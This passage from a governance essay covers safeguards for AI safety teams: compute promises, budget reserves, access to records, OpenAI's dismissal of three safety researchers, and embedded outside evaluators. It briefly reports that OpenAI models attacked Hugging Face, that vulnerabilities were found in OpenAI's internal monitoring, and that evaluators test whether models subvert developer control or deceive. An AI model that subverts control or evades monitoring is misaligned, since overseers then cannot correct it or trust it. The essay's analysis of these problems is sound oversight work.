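People on these councils understand the models and can hear about a problem during training, long before a part-time director would. But they are also part of the management that a safety team may need protection from. A chief operating officer who chairs a safety review, for example, also has to help the company meet its targets. The councils therefore resemble OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group more than its committee of directors.

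Alphabet's board is the next independent check, but it also oversees search, advertising, cloud computing and several other businesses. Two of its directors, Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the shareholder votes, so other shareholders cannot outvote them if they want a model released.

### The three companies compared

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Google DeepMind's councils |
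|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop a release? | Yes, under the 2025 commitments | No, but it can replace directors who could | It can withhold approval of a response plan, though senior management could probably overrule it |
| Does it have its own staff? | None publicly known in September 2026 | The 2023 announcement mentioned none | It uses the company's staff |
| Can safety staff reach it without passing through management? | Partly, through the regular contact promised in 2024 | The 2024 safety policy gave them no route | No, because the councils are part of management |
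| Who can remove its members? | The foundation's board, where nine of 11 directors also sit on the company's board | Fellow trustees can decline to re-elect them; a shareholder supermajority can change the rules | Company management |

OpenAI's committee has the most formal power over a release, but Anthropic's trustees are harder for a chief executive to replace. A company could combine these advantages by giving a committee the power to halt releases and letting people with no stake in the company choose its members. It would still face the problem of information, which none of the three has clearly solved.

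Lack of time is a large part of that problem. If major releases come about 110 days apart, a director who gives the committee two days a month has roughly seven working days between releases to follow the tests, the security of the company's systems and any recent incidents. Three or four analysts who worked only for the committee could read the full results and speak to researchers alone. They would need the same protection against dismissal as the head of safety, with the committee deciding whether to dismiss them.

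Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments to OpenAI's advisory group and that the group's members be protected from removal. Letting the committee choose the group's chair would go further, but it seems justified because the chair makes the group's final decisions. The chief executive could still appoint the other members, who need to know the company's products, and would still receive the group's advice.

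To check whether its oversight works, a board can ask the committee to list the last ten serious problems it considered and who first reported each one. If executives reported all ten, they may simply be honest, but the committee has no evidence that it would hear about a problem they preferred to keep quiet.

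## Money, staff and computing power

A company can stop a safety team from doing its work without removing anyone from it. Suppose an AI company's eleven safety researchers keep their jobs, their manager and their reporting line to the board, but the company leaves four posts vacant and gives half the team's chips to a product group. The researchers can still attend meetings and comment on the next model, but they can no longer finish testing it before the launch.

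A safety research team needs money for salaries, permission to hire, and computing power. Different people often control these. A board may approve the budget while a personnel department decides who can hire and a research executive allocates the chips. Computing power matters more to a safety research team than to most watchdogs, because the team's experiments need the same chips that the company uses to train new models and serve customers. An impacts team usually needs fewer chips, but more analysts and more money for surveys.

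### What watchdogs give up when they lose staff

The best recent figures are in *Oversight diminished* (2026), the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service's analysis of inspectors general in cabinet departments. By the end of May 2026, the average office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. From October 2025 to March 2026, the offices issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020 to 2024.

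| Inspector general's office | Change in staff since December 2024 | Change in investigative reports from the 2020–2024 average |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |
| Average cabinet department | −19% | −25% |

The three offices with the deepest staff cuts also had the steepest falls in investigative reports. According to the Partnership, this is because inspectors general choose most of their investigations themselves, and a short-staffed office gives up optional work first. Audits also fell, with the Education Department's office issuing 66% fewer.

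A safety team would probably make similar choices, continuing to run the tests that the company's published policy requires and giving up open-ended research into dangers nobody has listed yet. The company could then truthfully report that it had completed every required test.

These figures don't prove that losing staff caused the fall in output. The Partnership counted reports without judging their quality, though it saw little reason to think the offices had switched to fewer, more ambitious ones. A government shutdown also took up 43 of the 182 days in the period. The shutdown, which the Partnership discusses as a reason for late publication, may well have reduced the number of finished reports too. Trump had also dismissed 11 of the 13 inspectors general at cabinet departments, so most offices lost their head and much of their staff at around the same time.

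The Treasury is a partial exception. CREW, a group that campaigns for government ethics, reports in *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* that the Treasury's inspector general post has been vacant since 2019. The office had no permanent head to dismiss, so the loss of staff is a more likely cause of its 55% fall. But this is only one office, and it went through the same shutdown.

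Using a new dataset of inspectors general's reports, Drolc (2020) found in the doctoral dissertation *Unelected Oversight* that offices with larger budgets monitored a greater variety of issues. The link may not be causal, since an agency that takes on new programmes may give its inspector general both more money and more subjects to examine. If it is causal, a budget cut could narrow the range of issues a company's safety team examines. The board could easily miss this, because the reports it still received would look as thorough as before.

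### Posts and permission to hire

Protecting an office's budget does not protect its staffing, because an administration can still lay people off, pay them to leave, or not replace those who go. Congress sets the funding for inspectors general, which has not fallen on average since fiscal year 2024, according to Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs*, an earlier analysis for the Partnership. The average cabinet department's inspector general office still lost 10% of its staff in the first year of Trump's second term.

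A hiring freeze that lasted most of 2025 made this worse. *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (Rein and Kornfield, 2026) cites three people who said that acting inspectors general had to ask the heads of the agencies they monitor for permission to hire, even for posts exempt from the freeze. An agency head could gain influence this way without refusing any request, because an acting inspector general who needs six investigators has a reason to postpone a report that would annoy the person who approves them. The government's personnel office said that after the freeze it set up a committee of only inspectors general, so that they no longer needed their agency heads' permission to hire.

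The freeze applied to other government offices as well as watchdogs. Inspectors general's offices lost 16.6% of their staff between January 2025 and early 2026, while the rest of the civil service lost 12%. The AmeriCorps inspector general blamed the freeze and budget limits for having only two auditors left to carry out its mandatory audits. A general freeze at an AI company could likewise disable its safety team without anyone intending it.

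An AI company should let the head of safety fill any post in the approved budget without further approval, even during a hiring freeze. If the company is in serious financial trouble, the board's safety committee can decide which of the team's posts stay empty.

The board should also see how much the head of safety originally asked for, as Congress does with inspectors general. The Transportation Department's inspector general's office told Congress in its budget document that the White House had not followed the office's request, and that the proposed 13% cut would "substantially inhibit" its work.

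The White House's budget proposals for fiscal year 2027 also varied widely between offices. Piper found proposed cuts of 28% from 2024 levels for the watchdogs at the Interior and Justice departments, but only 2% at Health and Human Services and 6% at Defense, where Trump's appointees had recently taken over. Two offices are too few to show that the president rewards friendly watchdogs. Still, a board that sees a similar pattern after the head of safety is replaced should ask for an explanation.

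### Who releases the money

Congress appropriates money, the White House budget office releases it to agencies in portions, and the agencies spend it. Protect Democracy's *Tracking apportionments just got easier* explains that the middle step is called apportionment. It is meant to stop agencies from spending too much too early, but it also lets the budget office withhold money Congress has granted.

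On September 26, 2025, the budget office told the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency that it would release no money to the council for the fiscal year starting in October. The council trains inspectors general's staff, investigates complaints against inspectors general and runs a website for their reports. It had money available in an account that does not expire at the end of the year, so the government shutdown that began days later was not the cause, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025).

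The council told Congress that it would stop performing its legal duties and put 25 permanent employees on unpaid leave, according to The Hill's *Collins, Grassley call on White House budget office to unfreeze oversight funding*. At least 15 inspector general websites with whistleblower hotlines went offline because the council hosted them. Two senior Republican senators, Collins and Grassley (2025), wrote to the budget office that any harm would be "solely due" to the office's decision, and asked why it could not review the council's work while the council stayed open.

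The budget office soon released $5 million for the council's pandemic spending committee, enough for one quarter, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *OMB Releases $5 Million for PRAC Following Push by Grassley, Collins*. In November it released nearly $4.3 million for the council itself, to last until January 30. The senators' pressure probably helped, but by then the council had lost weeks of work.

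By March 2026 the council expected to need political appointees to approve its funding every quarter. Its chair was preparing to step down after months of conflict with the budget office. Cheryl Mason, who had worked on Trump's transition team in 2024, was about to win an uncontested vote to replace her. Rein and Kornfield reported that the inspectors general hoped Mason's election would improve the council's standing with the administration. If so, the budget office had influenced the choice of chair even though it had no vote.

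In the summer of 2026, a House committee approved a bill to abolish the council and give its work to the same budget office, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). The full House had not scheduled a vote by late September.

Whoever releases the money can therefore matter as much as whoever grants it, because a long enough delay has the same effect as a cut when the money has an expiry date. The council's case was one of many. Protect Democracy's *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* (2026), a critical count of the budget office's decisions, lists 164 appropriations for fiscal year 2026 with late releases. Protect Democracy also accuses the office of unlawfully delaying hundreds of millions of dollars for education research that expired in 2026.

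The same division of power can exist inside a company. A board might approve $40 million for safety research in January but leave a finance executive to authorise each quarter's spending. Transferring the money to the team's account automatically at the start of the year would be safer, because anyone who wanted to hold some back would first have to persuade the board.

### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

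OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power to AI safety research. On July 5, 2023, it announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team would look for ways to control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

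The wording left at least three questions open:

- **What was the 20% a share of?** "Secured to date" suggests the chips OpenAI had or had ordered in July 2023. The Decoder reported it that way, as a share of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post wrote of computing power OpenAI had secured "over the next four years", which could include later purchases.
- **When would it arrive?** The team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year, as a source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*.
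- **Who would receive it?** OpenAI promised the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its main bet, but expected many teams to contribute.

Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between quarterly meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published some work, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas.

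Sutskever was one of the directors who voted to remove Altman in November 2023, and he did not come back to work after Altman's return. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with computing power then got worse, while another said the team had faced them from the start. A shortage that began after the vote could be a reprisal, but one that existed from the start looks more like ordinary competition for chips. Both explanations could be true. Kahn's sources also said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments about how computing power was allocated, so his absence would have hurt the team even if nobody wanted to punish it.

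Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Goldman (2024) reported that the company planned to fold their work into its broader research. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by late August, including John Schulman, another co-founder. In September, William Saunders, a former member of the team, told a Senate hearing that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders, 2024).

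OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike publicly. They wanted safety work to focus on testing models under development, which suggests that they valued the Superalignment team's more theoretical research less than the team's leaders did. That is a legitimate disagreement. Every team at an AI company also wants more chips than it gets, and Kahn does not report how often executives refused other teams' requests. But OpenAI had made a public promise so that this team's work would not depend on such disagreements.

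In the summer of 2024, members of the U.S. Senate asked OpenAI whether it would honour the 20% commitment and, if not, what share of its computing power went to safety. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise over several years, and Altman repeated this online, as NDTV (2024) reported. OpenAI added that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. That scope is broader than in the 2023 announcement, which was about superintelligence.

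OpenAI may still be able to say it kept its promise. The four years end in July 2027, and work by many teams could count towards the total. Outsiders cannot check this claim, because they don't know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or how much it has used for safety research since.

No leading AI company appears to have published a more precise promise since then.

### What a promise of computing power should specify

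Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and promises its safety team 10%. Two years later, the company has 300 units. How much computing power the team is owed then depends on the wording of the promise.

| Wording of the promise | Team's units when the fleet is 100 | Team's units when the fleet is 300 | Share of the larger fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the fleet at signing | 10 | 10 | 3.3% |
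| 10% of the current fleet | 10 | 30 | 10% |
| One year's use of 10% of the fleet at signing, spread evenly over four years | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.8% |

When managers promise a safety team 10% of the company's computing power, they could mean a fixed amount or a share that grows with the company's fleet. If a company with 100 units promises the team a fixed 10 and the fleet then triples, the team still has 10 units, but its share falls from 10% to about 3.3%. If the company used the larger fleet to train a model that takes three times as much computing power to test, the team would need three times as long to test it with the same 10 units.

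Giving the team a share of the current fleet avoids this problem, but it is expensive and could give the team more than it can use. Some safety experiments work well on small models and don't need more computing power as the company grows. The team's computing power could also fall sharply if the company sold or lost part of its fleet. A sensible compromise would be a minimum of 10 units plus a percentage of any growth, with the board reviewing that percentage each year.

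A company that promises its safety team 10% of its computing power should specify which chips count toward the total. Excluding rented chips, or all the chips that serve customers, can make the team's share much smaller. The company should also measure the share by how much work the chips can do instead of how many there are, or managers could give the team the oldest ones. It should also state what priority the team has, because the share is of little use before a launch if a product group can interrupt the team's experiments whenever it is busy.

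### Budget floors and reserves

A protected budget is money, posts or computing power that managers cannot cut on their own authority during a set period. The simplest kind is a budget floor, a minimum that the team receives every year. The inspector general's office at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) is asking for one. According to GAO's *Semiannual Report to Congress, September 1, 2025 through March 31, 2026* (2026), the office is about to work under a new head of GAO for the first time, and the support it had from the previous one "is not assured". Current leaders support the request. This is a good time to ask, because managers who already fund a team properly give up little by promising to continue.

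A reserve is several years' resources set aside in advance. Suppose the imaginary safety team now receives 30 units. At the end of its first year, it publishes a finding that loses the company a large contract, and managers want to cut the team's computing power by half.

If managers approve the team's computing power every quarter, its allocation drops to 15 units within three months. An experiment that would have taken three months then takes six. Over the next two years, the team completes only half of its planned work, and it may avoid further unwelcome findings to prevent another cut.

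If the board set aside 30 units for three years at the start, the team keeps all 30 for the remaining two years. Managers can still argue for a smaller budget after that, but by then the launch is long past and people know whether the finding held up. The reserve also gives the researchers time to appeal to the board or look for other jobs.

A three-year reserve protects the team much less near its end. If the team reported an unwelcome finding two months before the reserve ran out, managers would have to wait only two months before they could cut its funding. The board can fix this by adding another year of funding each January, so that the reserve always covers at least the next two years.

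Computing power is harder to reserve than money because nobody can save unused chip time for later. The team therefore needs a right to a set amount each quarter. Extra money to rent chips elsewhere would be a poor substitute, since a company is unlikely to let an unreleased model leave its own systems. To avoid waste, the team could lend idle chips to other groups and recall them within a day or two.

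The main drawback of a reserve is that it also protects bad research. A team could spend two years on a method that stopped being useful after six months, while other researchers waited for chips. The board should therefore be able to reduce the reserve, but only after hearing from the head of safety without executives in the room. An emergency clause could let managers cut the team's resources immediately, but only by the same percentage as all other research teams.

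### An endowment and Meta's Oversight Board

A company can also give money to a trust that it does not control. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta gave the trust $130 million in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. According to the board, the trust can spend the contributions only on funding and managing the board, and they are irrevocable, so Meta cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes.

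Meta can still decide whether to give the Oversight Board more money. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop funding it after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs. In May, the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would secure the board's operations through 2028. He did not give the amount or promise anything for later years.

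The Oversight Board's trust works more like a long-lasting reserve than an endowment, which invests its capital and spends only part of it each year so that it can continue without new gifts. The board depends on additional payments from Meta, and its members know roughly when the money will run out. That may make them more careful about offending Meta as 2028 approaches, though there is no direct evidence that it has changed their decisions.

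To endow a safety team that costs $40 million a year, a company would have to contribute $1 billion at the start, assuming the trustees spend 4% of the fund annually. The largest AI developers could afford this, but most smaller ones could not. The fund should not hold the company's own shares, or the team would lose money whenever its findings hurt the share price. The trustees would also need to be independent of the company's executives.

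An endowment would suit an impacts team or an outside research group better than a team that tests unreleased models, because money cannot guarantee access to the company's chips. It also cannot guarantee that the company will give the team work. Platformer's sources said Meta had recently been sending the Oversight Board fewer cases and policy questions. An AI company could similarly show an endowed safety team fewer models without reducing its funding.

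## Access to records and contact with outside evaluators

A safety team with enough money and chips can still miss a danger if managers decide which models and records it sees. Suppose the imaginary company's eleven researchers ask for records of how the new model behaved when the company's own engineers used it. The product group promises the records but delivers them three weeks later, a week after the launch. The team has to leave the subject out of its report, even though nobody refused the request.

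A safety team needs the right to see records and to talk to outside evaluators, organisations separate from the company that test its models or examine its safety incidents. Managers can easily ignore a finding that nobody else knows about, and outsiders can catch mistakes in the team's own tests. The outsiders also depend on the staff, because someone who arrives for six weeks doesn't know which of several thousand test runs looked strange.

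The company has good reasons to limit both rights. A competitor could copy in weeks a training method that took a year to develop, and a hacker could use the details of an unfixed security flaw. Customers also expect privacy. This matters most for an impacts team, though it can often work with records that don't identify anyone. Even sensible rules will lead to some refusals, so a team's independence depends on who may refuse and how long the answer takes.

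### The dispute over "all records"

The Inspector General Act of 1978 entitled inspectors general to "all records" available to their agencies. In 2010 lawyers at the FBI began to argue that the phrase did not cover grand jury testimony, wiretaps or credit reports, because other laws restricted who could see them. Their objections delayed audits by the Justice Department's inspector general, whose office had previously received such material. The Peace Corps used a similar argument to withhold from its inspector general details of sexual assaults that volunteers had reported. Disputes like these led inspectors general to complain jointly to Congress in 2014.

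In July 2015 the Justice Department's lawyers largely agreed with the FBI. They concluded that the word "all" did not override the other laws, so the inspector general could see the protected material for some reviews but not for others. Senior officials had been granting permission case by case, which kept the audits going but left the inspector general dependent on people the office might have to criticise.

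Under the Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016, a federal agency must give its inspector general timely access to records regardless of other laws, unless Congress has expressly limited the access of inspectors general. An AI company's charter needs a similar clause. If it grants access only to "all relevant records", the company's lawyers can decide that a confidentiality policy or a security rule takes priority. The charter should override the company's other policies and list its exceptions by name.

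Even a clear legal right to records does not guarantee cooperation. *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* reports that in early 2026 the inspector general at Homeland Security told lawmakers the department had withheld records in investigations. Secretary Kristi Noem's office had confirmed asking for a full list of the inspector general's open investigations, amid concerns that it wanted to stop the ones it disliked. Inspectors general cannot subpoena federal agencies, so this one could do little except complain.

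The request for a list may have had an ordinary purpose, since the secretary supervises the inspector general. But officials with such a list also know which records and witnesses to worry about. They can sometimes learn this directly from an inspector general. Two people told the same reporters that the acting inspector general at the Social Security Administration met regularly with the agency's commissioner and gave him information about her work because she wanted to stay on good terms with him.

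If safety researchers have to request each file, a manager can work out from the requests what they suspect. An AI company can avoid much of this problem by giving the safety team standing access to the systems the company's engineers use. It should cover every version of a model saved during training, other teams' test results, records of how staff use models inside the company, incident reports, and the documents used to make each release decision. Security staff should log what the researchers open, because someone who stole a researcher's account could do serious damage, but security staff should not pass the logs to product managers.

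Some records, such as personnel files and legal advice, will stay closed. If the company refuses access to anything else, it should do so in writing within two working days and send a copy to the board's safety committee. If the committee receives thirty refusals in a quarter, it has good reason to question the chief executive.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. METR relies on donations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have given it access to their models.

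Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation. He had also looked into why it had become harder for humans to monitor OpenAI's newest models by reading their reasoning. Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, had been a founding member of Apollo Research, another outside evaluator. He was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

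The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside safety organisation.

On October 9, OpenAI added that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also described a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face incident or to anyone's communication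 with METR.

Korbak gives a different account. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He was told in a meeting with the head of safety that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their joint letter of October 8, Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time.

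Balesni's outside contacts were part of his work on the agreement between companies. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported it. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

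Wang's dispute with OpenAI is over her access to an executive's email, which she says was the reason the company gave her. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they didn't. She says the executive's messages appeared in her inbox without any sign of whose they were. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked again for the access to end.

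All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the news site The Information, and say the article it published on September 1 harmed their own work. They had also heard rumours that they had shared a memo written for the board. They wrote that OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer.

On October 22, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

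People sometimes use disappearing messages to hide something, but many use them routinely for privacy. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping a record of what its staff tell outsiders about unreleased models, and disappearing messages prevent that. Neither the company's public statement nor the researchers' letter mentioned Signal, so both sides left out something relevant.

By late October OpenAI had not said publicly what the three did or what information was involved. It may have good reasons, since employers rarely publish evidence in personnel cases and this evidence is presumably confidential. But outsiders cannot tell whether someone gave away an important secret or OpenAI used minor breaches to remove people it found troublesome. The three cases may also have different explanations.

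OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher. OpenAI formally warned him after he wrote to the board about weak security, and he says the company later told him that raising those concerns was a reason for his dismissal. It also accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information, which he denies, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. The two disputes show how hard it is for outsiders to judge an alleged breach of confidentiality, but they don't establish a pattern of retaliation.

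The three researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board and to two advisory groups. They made three recommendations but did not ask for their jobs back. The first was that OpenAI keep its promise to bring outside evaluators into the company. The second was that it not go ahead with developments that make its models harder to monitor. The third was that it reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and state clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

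They also wrote that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. The dismissals could have that effect even if OpenAI was right to make them. Employees who know only that colleagues lost their jobs after working with outsiders cannot tell what to do differently, so their safest choice is to avoid outsiders.

### Rules for working with outsiders

OpenAI and the researchers may both be right when OpenAI says its policies were clear and the researchers say it was still writing the rules. A company can have a clear general ban on sharing confidential information without having worked out how the ban applies to someone whose job is to explain confidential events to an investigator. Suppose an evaluator asks why a monitoring system missed an attack, and a full answer would describe an unreleased model. The employee can answer and risk breaching the ban, or wait days for a lawyer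 and make the company look as if it is hiding something.

General whistleblower protections probably don't cover most contact between employees and outside evaluators. An OpenAI policy forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns and confirms their right to report to government agencies. But METR, an outside evaluator, is not a government agency, and an employee who answers its questions is usually doing ordinary work, not reporting wrongdoing.

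A company should therefore agree on a written protocol with each evaluator before an incident. The protocol should begin with a list, from both the company and the evaluator, of a few people who may speak for them. In it, the company should also confirm that these conversations are part of its employees' jobs. With such a document, Korbak and OpenAI would at least have agreed on what his job was. The head of safety should be able to add a name the same day, because investigators often discover that the person with the answer is not on the list.

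The protocol should then say who can clear each class of information, and how quickly. A company might start with something like this:

| Information | Example | Who clears it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, or covered by the agreement with the evaluator | Logs of the incident under investigation | The named employee | None |
| Confidential | An unreleased model's test results | Head of safety | One working day |
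| Highly sensitive | A training method that competitors could copy | Heads of safety and security together | Three working days |
| Restricted to company systems | The model itself; customers' private conversations | Nobody may send it out, but the evaluator can apply to examine it on site | Three working days for an answer |

Missing a time limit should have consequences. If an employee asks to share a confidential item and the head of safety does not answer within a day, the employee should be free to share it. Sharing highly sensitive material without an answer would be reckless, so those requests should go to the chair of the board's safety committee if a deadline is missed or there is a disagreement. The head of security should be able to object only on security grounds, and should put those grounds in writing.

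The company should also provide a messaging channel that keeps records and is as easy to use as Signal, because otherwise staff will use Signal. The records protect employees as well as the company, since they show exactly what employees shared. If the work stays on that channel, the company has less reason to ask for anyone's personal phone.

People who exchange hundreds of messages during an emergency will make mistakes. If any mistake could cost them their jobs, they will share as little as possible and conceal their mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration has long addressed this problem by generally waiving the penalty for a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a programme run by NASA, with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

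An AI company could similarly promise not to dismiss anyone for accidentally disclosing information or opening a file, if the person reports it within two days. If Wang's account is accurate, this rule would have protected her. It should not protect someone who knowingly ignores a refusal or keeps making the same mistake. OpenAI alleges a pattern of violations, so the rule might not have protected the three, but someone would have had to examine the evidence to find out.

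That examination should come before a dismissal. The researcher should have the same chance to see and answer the evidence as the head of safety would, and if the company fears a leak, it can suspend the researcher's access on full pay. Requiring the head of safety's consent would not be enough, because by Korbak's account the head of safety was in the meeting where Korbak lost his job. Members of the board's safety committee who had no part in the decision should hear the case, and they could do so in private to address the company's concern about revealing secrets. If OpenAI's evidence is strong, a hearing would have taken perhaps two weeks and given its remaining staff a better reason to accept the result.

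A detailed protocol could also make things worse. Each additional rule is another one that employees can break, and a manager who wants a pretext to punish an employee could search months of messages for one missing approval. A purely procedural breach should therefore lead to a warning unless it caused serious harm. The protocol should also be short enough for an employee to remember during an emergency, when people can probably apply no more than four classes of information correctly.

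### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to work mainly on nearly finished models, shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described an arrangement of this kind, in which testers signed confidentiality agreements and by default received models intended for the public, with deeper access when a test needed it. OpenAI offered to pay them, but never made payment depend on the results.

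Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this kind of testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, long before selling it. These risks also depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which an evaluator cannot learn by testing the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be one of the evaluators inside the companies, but its argument is sound.

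In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found vulnerabilities in the older version they examined. OpenAI told METR that it had patched those affecting the version in use. METR said it had not evaluated that claim, according to EconoTimes.

The January 2026 proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* includes deep, secure access to non-public information in its definition of an audit. It describes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Evaluators who see only what a company selects could probably reach only the lower levels. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disputes.

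In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to let evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Sam Altman made OpenAI's promise on September 12, after Anthropic had made a similar one. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes this as employee-level access, though Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

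OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the companies' terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Scope |
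|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models and training records |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest training run of its kind; METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models |
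| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These agreements do not yet fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant more. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits may prevent Apollo from determining whether the models would act against users.

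Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but he thinks the company is probably retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The company may still widen the access. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Unless Congress passes one of the bills that would place government evaluators in AI companies, OpenAI can largely decide for itself how much access to give.

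One reason to start small is that an evaluator who works inside two competing companies could carry secrets from one to the other, even by accident. OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and it approves each member of Transluce's team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone, but OpenAI should have to say which one applies.

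Financial ties can also compromise evaluators' independence. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's financial arrangement is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down.

Some of the terms would be worth copying for a company's own safety team. Transluce will report publicly what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It can take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings. OpenAI's own researchers have no equally clear public guarantee that they can reach the committee. A safety team could send the committee a list of its own declined requests every quarter with very little extra work.

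The evaluators will also depend on conversations with OpenAI's staff. Apollo may not publish anything based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule should keep rumours out of the reports, but it may also make an employee's warning useful mainly as a hint about where to look.

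OpenAI's protocols for the pilots cover these discussions, so the company has begun to write some of the rules that the dismissed researchers asked for. It is not yet clear whether employees trust these rules. Apollo could get a rough idea by counting how many people approach its team without a manager's introduction. If nobody does in four months, the committee should ask the staff why.

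## The right to publish

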